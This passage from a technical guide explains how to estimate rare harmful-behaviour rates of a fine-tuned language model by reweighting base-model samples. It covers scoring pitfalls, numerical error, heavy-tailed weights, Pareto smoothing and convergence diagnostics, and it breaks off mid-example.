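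Truncation rules keep an active set of tokens at each step and remove the rest. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common ones: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold, and min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. The sampler then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, rescaling raises these probabilities by up to about 5% per token, and logging the rescaled values accounts for the increase.

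Logging cannot recover the tokens that truncation removed. If the base model opens its reply with "Sure" 3% of the time, a top-p of 0.95 may remove that opening. The support condition then fails if most of the fine-tuned model's harmful responses begin that way. The safest choice is therefore to sample q without truncation. When Qi and colleagues needed comparable probabilities, they replaced their model's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 with a temperature of 1.0 and no top-p.

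Truncation in the deployed version of p does not break the support condition, because any response that p cannot give has a weight of zero. But the scorer has to rebuild p's active set at every position, which requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Truncation also gives most long base-model responses a weight of zero. If 2% of the base model's tokens fall outside p's active set, only about one 500-token response in 24,000 has a weight above zero.

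### Scoring the same response under both models

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A base model may have no template and may work better with a plain transcript. The two models' prompts can differ because any distribution over responses can serve as the sampler if its probabilities are available. The weight p(y | p's prompt) / q(y | q's prompt) is therefore valid.

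p's prompt should match the one used in deployment, including the system message and the thinking-mode setting. Differences in the prompt can have a large effect. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the first-token KL divergences changed more than two hundredfold with the template. The sum excludes tokens that the template supplies, because the model does not choose them.

The end of the response needs similar care. A base model may stop with an end-of-text token and its tuned version with an end-of-turn token. Looking up the same id under both would then make nearly every weight close to zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the end of a string as an event instead of a symbol. This suggests comparing each model's total probability of stopping at that point, summed over all the tokens that would stop it. Leaving this factor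 out can also distort the weight. If p would stop there with a probability of 0.9 and q with a probability of 0.05, the weight is 18 times too small.

A response that reaches the length limit has no such factor. Its score covers the tokens it contains, and the estimate applies to p under the same limit. Discarding these responses, or closing the batch once enough short ones have finished, makes a response's inclusion in the sample depend on the response itself. If harmful answers tend to be long, the estimate will then be too low. Li and colleagues describe deferring long responses and filtering by reward as faults of this kind.

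A scorer that saves a response as text and encodes it again may score a token sequence that q never produced, because the same text can correspond to many token sequences. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokeniser (the program that converts text to tokens) always encodes "Thing" as "T" followed by "hing", but a model can also generate it as "Th" followed by "ing". Joining the prompt and response before encoding can also merge tokens across the boundary between them.

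Storing the token ids avoids this. If the two models share a tokeniser, there is also no need to sum over alternative encodings, because the importance-sampling identity holds for token sequences. An old log that contains only text is harder to use. The usual encoding tends to be the most probable one, so scoring it under both models gives an approximation, but the log doesn't record which responses were encoded differently.

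Many models write a chain of reasoning before the answer. The weight must cover both, even if the judge sees only the answer. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to reasoning models that does this, but they did not test it. Scoring only the answer, given q's reasoning, estimates how often p would misbehave if it always answered after q's reasoning instead of its own. Computing the true probability of the answer alone would require summing over every possible chain of reasoning. The method therefore cannot be used with a service that returns a summary of the reasoning instead of its tokens.

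*Tool results.* An agent's transcript also includes text from its environment, such as search results and program output. The probability of the full transcript includes the chance that the environment returns each of these, given everything before it. If the environment is the same for both models, these factors cancel in the weight, so the sum runs over only the model's own tokens, with the tool results left in the context. Angell and colleagues' formula for conversations has the same structure, with a simulated user's messages in place of tool results.

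A common mistake is to include the tool results in the sum. This adds errors, because the probability a model assigns to a search result is not the probability that the search engine returns it. The cancellation fails if the environment has changed, for instance if the base model's logs predate an update to the search engine.

### Dividing by length

Code borrowed from reinforcement learning may divide L by the number of tokens before exponentiating, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO, a widely used training method, does this to keep its updates stable, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the geometric mean is biased as an importance weight.

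The bias is very large for rare behaviours. Take the earlier case with r at 2% and μ at one in a hundred thousand, and suppose that every harmful response has 500 tokens and a weight of 0.0005. Then L is −7.6, or −0.015 per token, and the normalised weight is 0.985. The estimate is 1.97%, which is close to the base model's own rate and nearly two thousand times too high. The effective sample size would still be close to 100%, because all the normalised weights are close to one.

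### Numerical error

Even with the right formula, each token's log-probability carries some error. The effect on the weight depends on whether these errors cancel. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, their total grows with the square root of the sequence length, whereas a constant bias of 0.005 nats per token adds up in proportion to the length.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of L from noise | Typical factor | Shift in L from bias | Factor |
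|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 5 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

So at 1,000 tokens the bias distorts the weights far more than the noise does, even though it is half the size of the noise at each token. The bias is also harder to notice. If the responses have similar lengths, it multiplies all their weights by about the same factor, which barely changes the effective sample size because that depends only on the weights' relative sizes.

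The best measurements of such errors come from reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the responses and another computes the updates. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the same response even with identical model weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to different implementations of the same operations and to the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the total because of rounding. A change in batch size can alter that order, so a response's score may depend on how many other responses are in its batch.

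In that work's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap per token was small, but the largest was nearly 1 nat. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs gave most tokens almost identical probabilities, but at one position they assigned the highest probability to different tokens.

Li and colleagues measured how much the sampler's precision contributes, using Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. With a BF16 sampler and identical weights, the discrepancy was below 0.001 nats per token. With a sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format that speeds up generation, it was about 0.02 nats per token and reached 8.9 nats over long responses. Sampling in FP8 and then recomputing q's probabilities in BF16 could therefore make a typical weight wrong by a factor of about 7,000.

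Using the log-probabilities that the FP8 sampler recorded removes this error, because the FP8 version is the model that produced the samples. But the mismatch still adds to the distance between the sampler and p. A divergence of 8.9 nats is close to the bottom row of the earlier table, where one effective sample took hundreds of millions of draws. If we sample from a compressed copy of the base model, generating the extra responses may take far more computing time than the compression saves.

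Higher precision reduces the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities. Qi and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of several competition mathematics problems, then scored them with the same weights in the training software. In BF16, the gap for a whole response grew with the response's length. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, it was about 24 times smaller. The model's accuracy on the problems was about the same in both formats, so a benchmark score is not evidence that the probabilities agree.

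The weights are harder to compute correctly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks in the two programs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the gap was tightly concentrated around zero in an ordinary dense model but had a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model. After reinforcement learning, the average squared ratio at a single token was above 22, whereas perfect agreement would make it 1.

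Yu and colleagues also show where the errors fall. They measure the disagreement between the programs as a shift ε in the log-odds of the sampled token, which makes the token's ratio

k = 1 + (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

where p is the token's probability. The spread of ε barely depended on the model's confidence, so the same disagreement moves the ratio much more for an uncertain token than for a near-certain one. With ε = 0.1, for example, the ratio is about 1.05 when p is 0.5 and 1.001 when p is 0.99. Base models sampled at full temperature probably produce more uncertain tokens than tuned ones, which would make their scores more exposed to this error.

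The numerator should come from the version of p that people will use. If a company serves p in FP8, scores from a BF16 copy are for a slightly different model, whose rare behaviours may also differ.

### Acceptance tests

The most informative test is to score a model against itself, by sampling a few hundred responses from q, scoring them under q with the software that will score p, and dividing by the recorded probabilities. Every weight should be very close to one. The test should include the longest responses, because an error too small to notice at 50 tokens may be serious at 5,000.

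If harmless numerical differences make the sampler and scorer two slightly different distributions, the weights still average one, so the mean of L should be about minus half its variance. A mean far from that value suggests a fault in the settings. To keep the resulting error in the estimate below 10%, the mean must be within about 0.1 nats of that value over the whole response, or 0.0001 nats per token for a 1,000-token response. Even the upper limit of 0.001 that Li and colleagues report for BF16 does not guarantee this.

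Plotting the differences by token position helps to find the cause. A steady drift suggests the wrong temperature or unrecorded truncation, while isolated jumps suggest retokenised text. A large difference at the first token usually comes from the template, and a large difference at the last token usually comes from the end marker.

The denominator in this test must be the probability the sampler recorded. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes 21 training runs in which the software instead recomputed the old probabilities with the model being trained. This compared the model with itself, so the ratios were always one and the log showed no problem, even though the true gap between sampler and learner reached 7 to 9 nats per token in some runs. Ratios of exactly one are therefore suspicious unless the software guarantees exact agreement between sampler and learner, as does VeXact, the engine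 built for the zero-mismatch experiments.

In real pipelines, the effective sample size is often smaller than the full batch even when the two models are supposed to be identical. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this when the sampler and learner share the same weights, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports an effective sample size of only 26% of the full sample for one such pair.

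A second self-scoring run, on ordinary responses from the deployed p, checks p's template and settings. The run on q doesn't test these. The average weight doesn't reveal errors in them either, because p with the wrong template is still a valid probability distribution and its weights still average one.

The average weight helps detect other faults. It should be one over all responses from q, harmful or not, and Zhang and colleagues' argument about later tokens implies the same for the opening tokens alone. The check works best on two similar models, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, or on the first 20 tokens of each response. When the models are far apart, the average depends on huge weights that a finite sample will probably miss. With 10,000 responses and a chi-squared divergence of 0.2, the standard error is 0.0045, so an average of 0.97 would clearly fail the check.

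If q can no longer produce some of p's responses, the expected average weight equals the share of p's responses that q can still produce. A top-p setting that removes 3% of p's output would therefore be detectable, but one that removes only the harmful responses would not, because it would lower the average by only one part in a hundred thousand.

The whole pipeline can be tested on the same easy pair by using reweighting to estimate how often responses from p contain something common, such as a numbered list, and comparing the estimate with a direct count from p. Pan's advice to run the code on a fixed input and compare the result with the written formula also applies. The phishing example would work as the input, since its four weights should be 3.0, 0.18, 0.025 and 0.15.

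The last test is to rescore a subset of responses under p in 32-bit precision. The subset should include a random selection and the harmful responses with the largest weights, because an error in one of those can change the whole estimate. If the scores change by a few hundredths of a nat with no trend, rounding is not a concern. If the change grows in proportion to length, the original scores are biased. If the deployed model runs in BF16, the 32-bit score is not necessarily the correct one, and a large change means that the estimated rate depends on the precision p runs in.

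## Forming the estimate when a few weights dominate

Correctly computed weights can still give a poor estimate if a few responses supply most of the total. In the phishing example, the larger harmful weight was only six times the smaller one. But for responses of several hundred tokens, the largest weight can be millions of times the smallest, and the estimate then depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include one or two particular responses.

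### Heavy tails and moments

A distribution of weights has a heavy tail if the probability of a weight above s falls only slowly as s grows. The usual model is a power law, like the one for rewards, in which this probability is proportional to s^(−1/k). Doubling s divides the probability by 16 when k is 0.25, but only by 2.7 when k is 0.7.

The tail determines which moments exist, the moment of order m being the average of w^m. A power law has finite moments of every order below 1/k. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, turn this around to define k for any set of weights:

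k = inf{k′ > 0 : E_q[w^(1/k′)] is finite}

Importance weights average one, so the true k cannot be above 1, although a value fitted to a sample can be. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives the convergence rates in the last column below. The error shrinks as N^(−1/2) when k is below one half, and as N^(k−1) when k is well above one half.

| k | Orders of finite moments | Mean and variance | Samples needed to halve the error |
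|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | below 4 | both finite | 4 times as many |
| 0.4 | below 2.5 | both finite | about 4 times |
| 0.7 | below 1.43 | only the mean | about 10 times |
| 0.9 | below 1.11 | only the mean | about 1,000 times |

An estimate can be unusable even when all the moments of its weights are finite. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution with thick tails and reweighted them to a normal distribution, in up to 1,024 dimensions. These weights have an upper bound, so all their moments are finite. But by 128 dimensions, only a few weights were noticeably above zero. A similar problem arises for long responses, where the number of tokens plays the role of the number of dimensions.

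### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

If the weights are log-normal and ln w has a variance of 20, the KL divergence is 10 nats, equivalent to 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Under q, ln w has a mean of −10, so the median weight is e^(−10), or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the mean weight is exp(−10 + 20/2) = 1. Half of that mean comes from weights above e^10, about 22,000, which occur in only one response in 260,000.

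A run of 10,000 responses has a 3.8% chance of including one. The runs without one have an average weight of 0.5, and the runs with one have an average of 13.7. Together they give the right answer:

0.962 × 0.5 + 0.038 × 13.7 ≈ 1

An unbiased estimate can therefore be too low in nearly every run. It is right on average over many runs, but an evaluator usually does only one run.

If the weights within A have this shape, the same arithmetic applies to a behaviour rate, with the number of harmful responses in place of the number of draws. A hundred harmful responses would be a lot for a rare behaviour, but about half of the runs with that many would contain no weight more than three times the average. Weights above that level account for 98% of the rate, so the estimate in runs without them would average about 2% of the true value.

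The standard error gives little warning that an estimate is unreliable. Yao and Tikhonov (2026), in *Post-stratified importance sampling*, point out that the true variance may be infinite, in which case the sample variance means nothing. When it is finite, a few extreme weights dominate the sample variance more than they dominate the mean, because the variance depends on their squares. A run that misses the large weights therefore gives both a low estimated rate and a small standard error.

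### Four ways to combine the weights

Write aᵢ for the judge's verdict on response i, which is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The plain estimate is the one used so far:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢaᵢ

The ordinary importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, and only the weights of samples that show the behaviour affect its variance. This makes it the natural choice for language models when no single one of those samples dominates. It is also the safest choice for averaging over thousands of prompts, because averaging reduces independent errors but not a shared bias.

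The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of responses:

μ̂ = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

variance ≈ (1/N) · E_q[w² · (1_A − μ)²]

The self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Statisticians often have to use it because they know their distributions only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the division. A language model's probabilities already sum to one, so this reason seldom applies. Self-normalising does remove a scoring error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, such as a constant bias per token when responses have similar lengths. But it is better to find and fix such an error, since it would no longer cancel if the lengths differed.

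Truncation puts a ceiling on the weights. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule that Edward Ionides proposed in 2008, where w̄ is the average weight:

w′ᵢ = min(wᵢ, √N · w̄)

The truncated estimate has finite variance whenever the mean weight is finite, so it works in principle for any k below 1, but the plain sum with truncated weights is biased downwards. The ceiling can also fail when one weight is enormous, because that weight raises w̄, and therefore the ceiling, enough to let other large weights through. Vehtari and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the truncated estimate for this reason.

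Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to them. The resulting estimate also has finite variance and some bias when k is between 0.5 and 1. Vehtari and colleagues compared raw, truncated and smoothed weights on exponential distributions, where they could calculate k exactly. Over 1,000 simulations with k at about 0.66, raw weights had the smallest bias and the largest spread. Truncation had the largest bias, and smoothing had slightly more spread than truncation. Smoothing had a lower root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread, than raw weights for all six sampling distributions they tried. Truncation did slightly better than smoothing for one of the six, at intermediate sample sizes.

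The variance can be reduced without adding bias, but the gains so far are modest. Re and colleagues used the next-token probabilities along each sampled response to cut the variance of an importance-sampling estimate of rare events by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations in their experiment. Their method would do little for an estimate in which one response supplies most of the total.

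### Pareto smoothing, step by step

The current procedure, from Vehtari and colleagues, starts with S weights in ascending order.

1. Choose the tail size, M = min(0.2S, 3√S), rounded down. This gives 20 weights out of 100 and 300 out of 10,000. A 2017 version took the top 20% at every sample size, which worked in practice but is wrong in the limit of very large samples. Yao and Tikhonov use the current rule too.

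2. Set a threshold u at the largest weight below the tail, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the M weights above it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape k:

   P(w > s | w > u) = (1 + k(s − u)/σ)^(−1/k)

This curve is chosen because, by a theorem from the 1970s, the tails of most familiar distributions come close to it above a high enough threshold.

3. Pull the fitted shape towards 0.5, by replacing k with (Mk + 5)/(M + 10). This has about the same effect as adding ten observations that favour 0.5. They make up a third of the evidence when M is 20 and about a tenth when M is 95.

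4. Replace the tail weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. The z-th smallest of the M weights becomes

   u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1]

This is close to the average value of the z-th smallest of M draws from the curve (the expected order statistic). Each response keeps its rank and gets a less erratic weight.

5. Lower any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight to that value. The fitted curve has no upper limit when k is positive, but the true weights may have one. In one of the paper's examples with bounded weights, the fitted k was 0.64 with 100 draws and −0.28 with 100,000, when the sample finally came near the bound.

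6. Form the estimate from the new weights, and treat it as unreliable if the fitted k is too high. (The threshold is about 0.7 for samples above 2,000.)

The Stan statistical software project provides a function for the procedure. By default, the function fits both tails and treats its input as ordinary weights, so a user with log weights has to change the settings.

### What changes for a rare behaviour

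Fitting the tail of all the weights would usually model the wrong responses. In the phishing example, the largest weight, 3.0, belongs to the refusal, which contributes nothing to the estimate. The relevant tail is that of w · 1_A, whose values are nearly all zero. With ten hits in 10,000 responses, the 300 largest values that the rule uses would be ten hits and 290 zeros.

It makes more sense to treat the n hits as the sample, and to split the plain estimate in the same way as the rate itself:

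μ̂ = (n/N) · (average weight of the hits)

Only the second factor has a tail to smooth, so the tail-size rule is applied to the number of hits. It gives 5 tail weights for 25 hits and 20 for 100. Getting 25 hits takes about 1,250 base-model responses when r is 2%, and about 250,000 when r is one in ten thousand. Even then, a fit to five weights is very rough.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend fitting k to the product of the weight and the quantity of interest as a diagnostic, but they advise against smoothing that product separately. In a self-normalised estimate, the numerator and denominator would then use different weights for the same responses, which adds bias. This objection does not apply to the plain estimate, which has no denominator of this kind, but the shortage of hits is still a problem there.

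Self-normalising brings in noise from outside A. Splitting its variance into harmful and harmless responses, and dividing by μ², gives

relative variance ≈ (1/N) · [(1 − μ)² · E_q[w² · 1_A]/μ² + E_q[w² · (1 − 1_A)]]

In the phishing example, the bracket is 9.8 + 2.7 = 12.5, compared with 9 for the plain estimate, so the typical error with 100 responses rises from 30% to about 35%. The error increases much more when the models are far apart. If the weights over all responses follow the log-normal case above, the average weight in most runs of 10,000 is about 0.5 or less, and dividing by it at least doubles an otherwise accurate estimate. In the occasional run that includes a harmless response with an enormous weight, the estimate instead drops close to zero.

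The standard ceiling for truncation is nearly useless here. In the earlier case with 28,000 base responses, a 2% reference rate and a behaviour rate of one in a hundred thousand, the average weight of a hit is 0.0005, while the ceiling is about √28,000, or 167. A hit at the ceiling would add 0.006 to the estimate, 600 times the true rate. To have any effect on a rare behaviour, the ceiling has to be based on the hits alone, for example √n times their average weight.

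A ceiling on the weights can only lower the estimate, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation. It reduces the weight of the harmful responses that the fine-tuned model favours most relative to the base model, and these may be the ones it gives in use. Root mean squared error, the measure behind most of the evidence for smoothing, counts an underestimate the same as an overestimate of the same size, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to count them differently.

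### Ten hits through four estimators

Suppose that 500 base-model responses contain ten hits, with these weights in units of 10⁻⁵:

2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 21, 30, 400

They add up to 0.005, and the last hit supplies 80% of that. Suppose also that the weights of all 500 responses add up to 250, an average of 0.5.

| Estimator | Calculation | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.005 / 500 | 10 |
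| Self-normalised | 0.005 / 250 | 20 |
| Truncated, ceiling from all weights | no hit reaches the ceiling of 11 | 10 |
| Truncated, ceiling from the hits | 0.00258 / 500 | 5.2 |
| Pareto-smoothed, fitted to the hits | 0.00175 / 500 | 3.5 |

The self-normalised estimate is twice the plain one only because the average weight is 0.5 instead of 1. Adding one more harmless response with a weight of 750 would raise the total weight to 1,000 and cut the self-normalised estimate from 20 to 5 per million, without changing the hits.

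Truncation based on the hits caps each weight at √10 times the hits' average weight of 50 units, or 158 units. This reduces the dominant weight from 400 to 158 units and roughly halves the estimate.

The tail-size rule for smoothing gives two weights, too few to fit a two-parameter curve. Using the top five instead puts the threshold at 8 units. The initial fit gives a k of about 1.5, which the pull towards 0.5 reduces to 0.82. The smoothed weights are then about 9, 12, 18, 30 and 82 units, instead of 10, 15, 21, 30 and 400. Without the pull, the top weight would be about 213 units and the estimate 6.5 per million. So a good part of the reduction comes from a default setting in the method that doesn't depend on this model's behaviour.

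The plain estimate has a standard error of 8 per million, nearly as large as the estimate itself. If the base model had happened to give a harmless response instead of the dominant hit, the estimate would have been five times lower, at 2 per million, and its standard error of 0.8 per million would have made it look far more precise.

A rough calculation shows that ten hits are too few to estimate the behaviour rate precisely. Suppose that the dominant hit represents a separate route to the behaviour, that every response by this route has the same weight, and that r is exactly 2%. Seeing the route once in ten hits gives a 95% interval of 0.25% to 44.5% for its share of the base model's harmful responses. The corresponding range for the behaviour rate is 2.4 to 37 per million. All the estimates in the table fall within that range, so the data give no reason to prefer the lower ones.

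It is sensible to report the plain estimate, state that one response contributes 80% of it, and draw more base-model responses. Another 4,500 would bring the expected number of hits to a hundred. If the route accounts for a tenth of hits, about ten of the hundred would take it, enough to estimate its contribution to within about a third. The smoothed estimate is still worth calculating, because a large gap between it and the plain estimate shows that the answer depends heavily on the tail.

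Yao and Tikhonov's method, another option for small samples, estimates the distribution of the weights and separately fits a smooth curve for the average of the quantity of interest at each weight. For a rare behaviour, this curve would give the probability that a response with a given weight is harmful. The curve is the same under p and q, so fitting it needs no reweighting. The method did well in simulations and in cross-validation of statistical models, but it assumes smooth, continuous distributions, and text is discrete. With ten hits, the curve would also be least certain at the large weights, where errors affect the estimate most.

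### Weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models has to deal with the same unstable weights, but for a different purpose. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains that training methods usually avoid whole-response weights because their variance is severe, and approximate them with token-level ratios. Many methods also clip the ratios. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), clipping is meant to keep the updated model close to the old one and to reduce the variance of the gradient. *ReSPO* (2026) instead reshapes whole-response ratios, differently for good and bad responses, so that the model still learns from responses that would contribute little under clipping.

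None of these adjustments is designed to give a correct rate. Clipping whole-response weights to a common range such as 0.8 to 1.2 would give an estimate close to the base model's rate, as would dividing by length.

*Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) uses Pareto tails during training. Its method sorts the ratios in each small batch, selects the most extreme with the same tail-size rule, and gives each one a target from a Pareto curve with k fixed at 0.33. The training objective then nudges the ratios towards their targets. One of the paper's examples has a k of 0.49, just inside the limit for finite variance, even though most of its ratios lie outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. Checking whether individual ratios fall within a clipping range is therefore a poor test of an estimate's reliability.

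The method performed well in Cho and Xu's tests on simulated robots and Atari games, but they did not test it on language models. It works by changing the model being trained until the ratios have a lighter tail. In an evaluation, however, the fine-tuned model is fixed, so the only way to lighten the tail without biasing the estimate is to sample from a different model.

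## Reading the diagnostics and knowing what they miss

Several diagnostics can help an evaluator decide whether to report an estimate, draw more responses from the base model, or look for a different reference model. They can be calculated from the weights and verdicts already collected. A bad reading is usually good evidence against the estimate, but a good one is much weaker evidence for it, because the batch contains only what the base model happened to produce.

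### Effective sample size

The ESS measures how evenly the responses share the total weight:

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, N, if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum of 30% of N, which limits the increase in variance to a factor of 3.3.

For a rare behaviour, the overall ESS mostly reflects responses that don't show the behaviour. In the phishing example, the ESS is about 37% of the batch, and nearly all of the loss comes from refusals, which have a weight of 3.0. A low overall ESS may therefore not harm the plain estimate, but it is a real problem for the self-normalised one.

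The same formula is more useful when applied to the hits alone, where aᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise:

ESS_A = (Σwᵢaᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²aᵢ

estimated relative variance of the plain estimate = 1/ESS_A − 1/N

ESS_A is therefore the equivalent of the number of hits in direct sampling. A typical error of 30% requires an ESS_A of about 11, and 10% requires about 100. The hundred phishing responses had 21 hits but an ESS_A of 10.3. The ten-hit batch from the previous section, where one response supplied 80% of the total, had an ESS_A of 1.5.

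ESS_A can also improve because the sample missed a dominant hit. If the base model had given a harmless response instead of that dominant hit, ESS_A would have risen from 1.5 to 5.5 while the estimate fell from 10 per million to 2 per million. ESS_A is undefined when there are no hits.

Reinforcement learning software often reports an ESS for individual tokens, which can't replace the ESS for whole responses. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* explains that the token ESS doesn't multiply ratios along a response, so length alone doesn't lower it. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 per token, the token ESS is 98%, but the whole-response ESS at 500 tokens is about 0.005%.

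### Pareto k

In the 2017 version of their paper, Vehtari and colleagues divided the values of k into bands. The third moment stops being finite at the 1/3 boundary, and the variance stops being finite at the 1/2 boundary.

| Fitted k | Reason for the band | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | The third moment is finite, so the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees fast convergence to a normal distribution | Raw, truncated and smoothed weights all work well |
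| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, so the central limit theorem holds | The error of the raw estimate grows considerably near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but simulations still converged at a useful rate | Smoothed estimates and their error bars are usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | The mean is finite, but simulations converged too slowly | Unreliable |
| 1 or more | A power law with this shape has no finite mean | Unreliable, possibly with a large bias |

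The boundary at 0.7 comes from simulations instead of a theorem. The latest version of the method also makes the limit stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the rule for S samples:

k < min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7)

Without the cap of 0.7, this is the same as requiring more than 10^(1/(1 − k)) samples. That is 100 samples when k is 0.5, about 2,200 when it is 0.7, 100,000 when it is 0.8, and ten billion when it is 0.9. When k is over the limit, R Documentation's *pareto_diags* suggests that a larger sample may help, but the size needed quickly becomes impractical as k increases.

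For a behaviour rate, the fit uses only the hits, so S should be the number of hits. The limit on k is then 0.28 for 25 hits, 0.5 for 100 and 0.67 for 1,000. For ten hits the limit is zero, and the estimated k will rarely be that low because the fit pulls it towards 0.5.

A common adjustment makes the fit much less useful for estimating a behaviour rate. If the quantity of interest, h, can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues fit k to √(1 + h²)·w instead of h·w. For a yes-or-no verdict, this multiplies the weights of hits by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged. In the phishing example, the template's weight would rise from 0.15 to 0.21 and the refusal's would stay at 3.0, so the fit would still describe the refusals.

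A high k is a good reason to reject an estimate even when the tail of the weights isn't a power law. In the earlier log-normal case, where ln w had a variance of 20, every moment is finite and the true k is zero. But fitting k to the largest 300 of 10,000 weights would give roughly 1.7, and an estimate from that batch would be poor. A low k is less informative. If all the hits in a batch came by one route and have similar weights, k will be low even if the batch missed another route with much larger weights.

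### The average weight

As in the scoring tests, the weights of all the base model's responses should average one:

w̄ = (1/N) Σwᵢ, with standard error s/√N

Here s is the standard deviation of the weights. An average weight more than about two standard errors from one suggests faulty scoring or, if it is below one, a gap in the base model's coverage. The check requires the original weights, since self-normalised weights always average one.

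Random scoring errors can hide a shortfall in the average weight. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for text-generating diffusion models, but it applies to any importance weight. Even if the errors in the log weight average zero, the weight is too high on average, because a positive error raises it more than an equal negative error lowers it. Normally distributed errors with variance ν multiply the average weight by exp(ν/2). If they arise in the scoring step alone, errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per response would raise the average weight by 4.6%, enough to hide the loss of 4% of the fine-tuned model's output.

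### Variance, the largest weight and growth with N

Evaluators often judge convergence by the estimated variance and stop sampling when it is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this is fundamentally flawed. They proved that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that does not depend on the two distributions, but real convergence can take arbitrarily long. Their bound on that sample size is huge (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem is an objection in principle and gives no practical guidance.

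In their example, they sampled the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted it to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They estimated the average weight, whose true value is one. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, where the true standard error is about 1.7. A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but doesn't guarantee it. The problem can be even plainer for a rare behaviour, because a batch without hits has an estimated variance of exactly zero.

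Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimates of the KL divergence to fail in much the same way, because those too rely on importance sampling being accurate. They propose the largest weight's share of the total:

Q = max wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Strictly, their diagnostic is the average of Q over repeated batches, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. In the coin example, it correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They also tried it on random paths across a 10 × 10 grid, a problem Donald Knuth had studied. The average Q was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to fall noticeably at around 10,000, and was tiny by 100,000.

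For a behaviour rate, the relevant share is Q, the largest hit's share of the hits' total weight. The effective sample size, ESS_A, is always at least 1/Q, so a share below 10% keeps the estimated error below about 32%, and a share below 1% keeps it below 10%. A share below 1% requires more than a hundred hits.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also constructed a case in which their own diagnostic fails. Suppose the sampled distribution is uniform over a million items, and the target puts half its probability on one of those items and spreads the other half uniformly over all of them. That item's weight is about 500,000, and every other weight is 0.5. A batch of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing the item. All the weights in the batch are then equal, so the largest share is 0.0001 and the ESS is 100%, even though the batch misses half of the target's probability. The average weight would reveal the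 failure, because it would be 0.5 instead of one.

Another check is to recalculate the estimate and its variance as the batch grows. If all is well, each doubling of N should cut the standard error by about 30% and move the estimate by no more than the error bars suggest. Sudden upward jumps in the estimate and a steadily growing estimated variance of the weights are bad signs. Vehtari and colleagues saw both in simulations with infinite-variance weights, including large jumps in the running average after 100,000 draws.

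There is no standard threshold for stability, and a flat curve may only mean that no important response has turned up yet. Repeating the whole run has the same weakness, since Yang and colleagues note that even a set of repeated runs can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the average squared error. They therefore tested their method on events with known rates and reported how many orders of magnitude separated the estimates from the true rates in 95% of runs. An evaluator estimating an unknown rate can't make this comparison.

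### A failure that passes the checks

Suppose fine-tuning has taught the model a new kind of harmful answer. The fine-tuned model gives such answers with probability 0.001, while the base model gives them with a total probability of 10⁻⁹. Neither model produces anything else harmful. On all other responses the two models are similar, and the importance weights have a standard deviation of about one. An evaluator draws 10,000 responses from the base model.

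The batch has only one chance in 100,000 of including the new answer. If the other weights are roughly log-normal, the evaluator will typically see these values:

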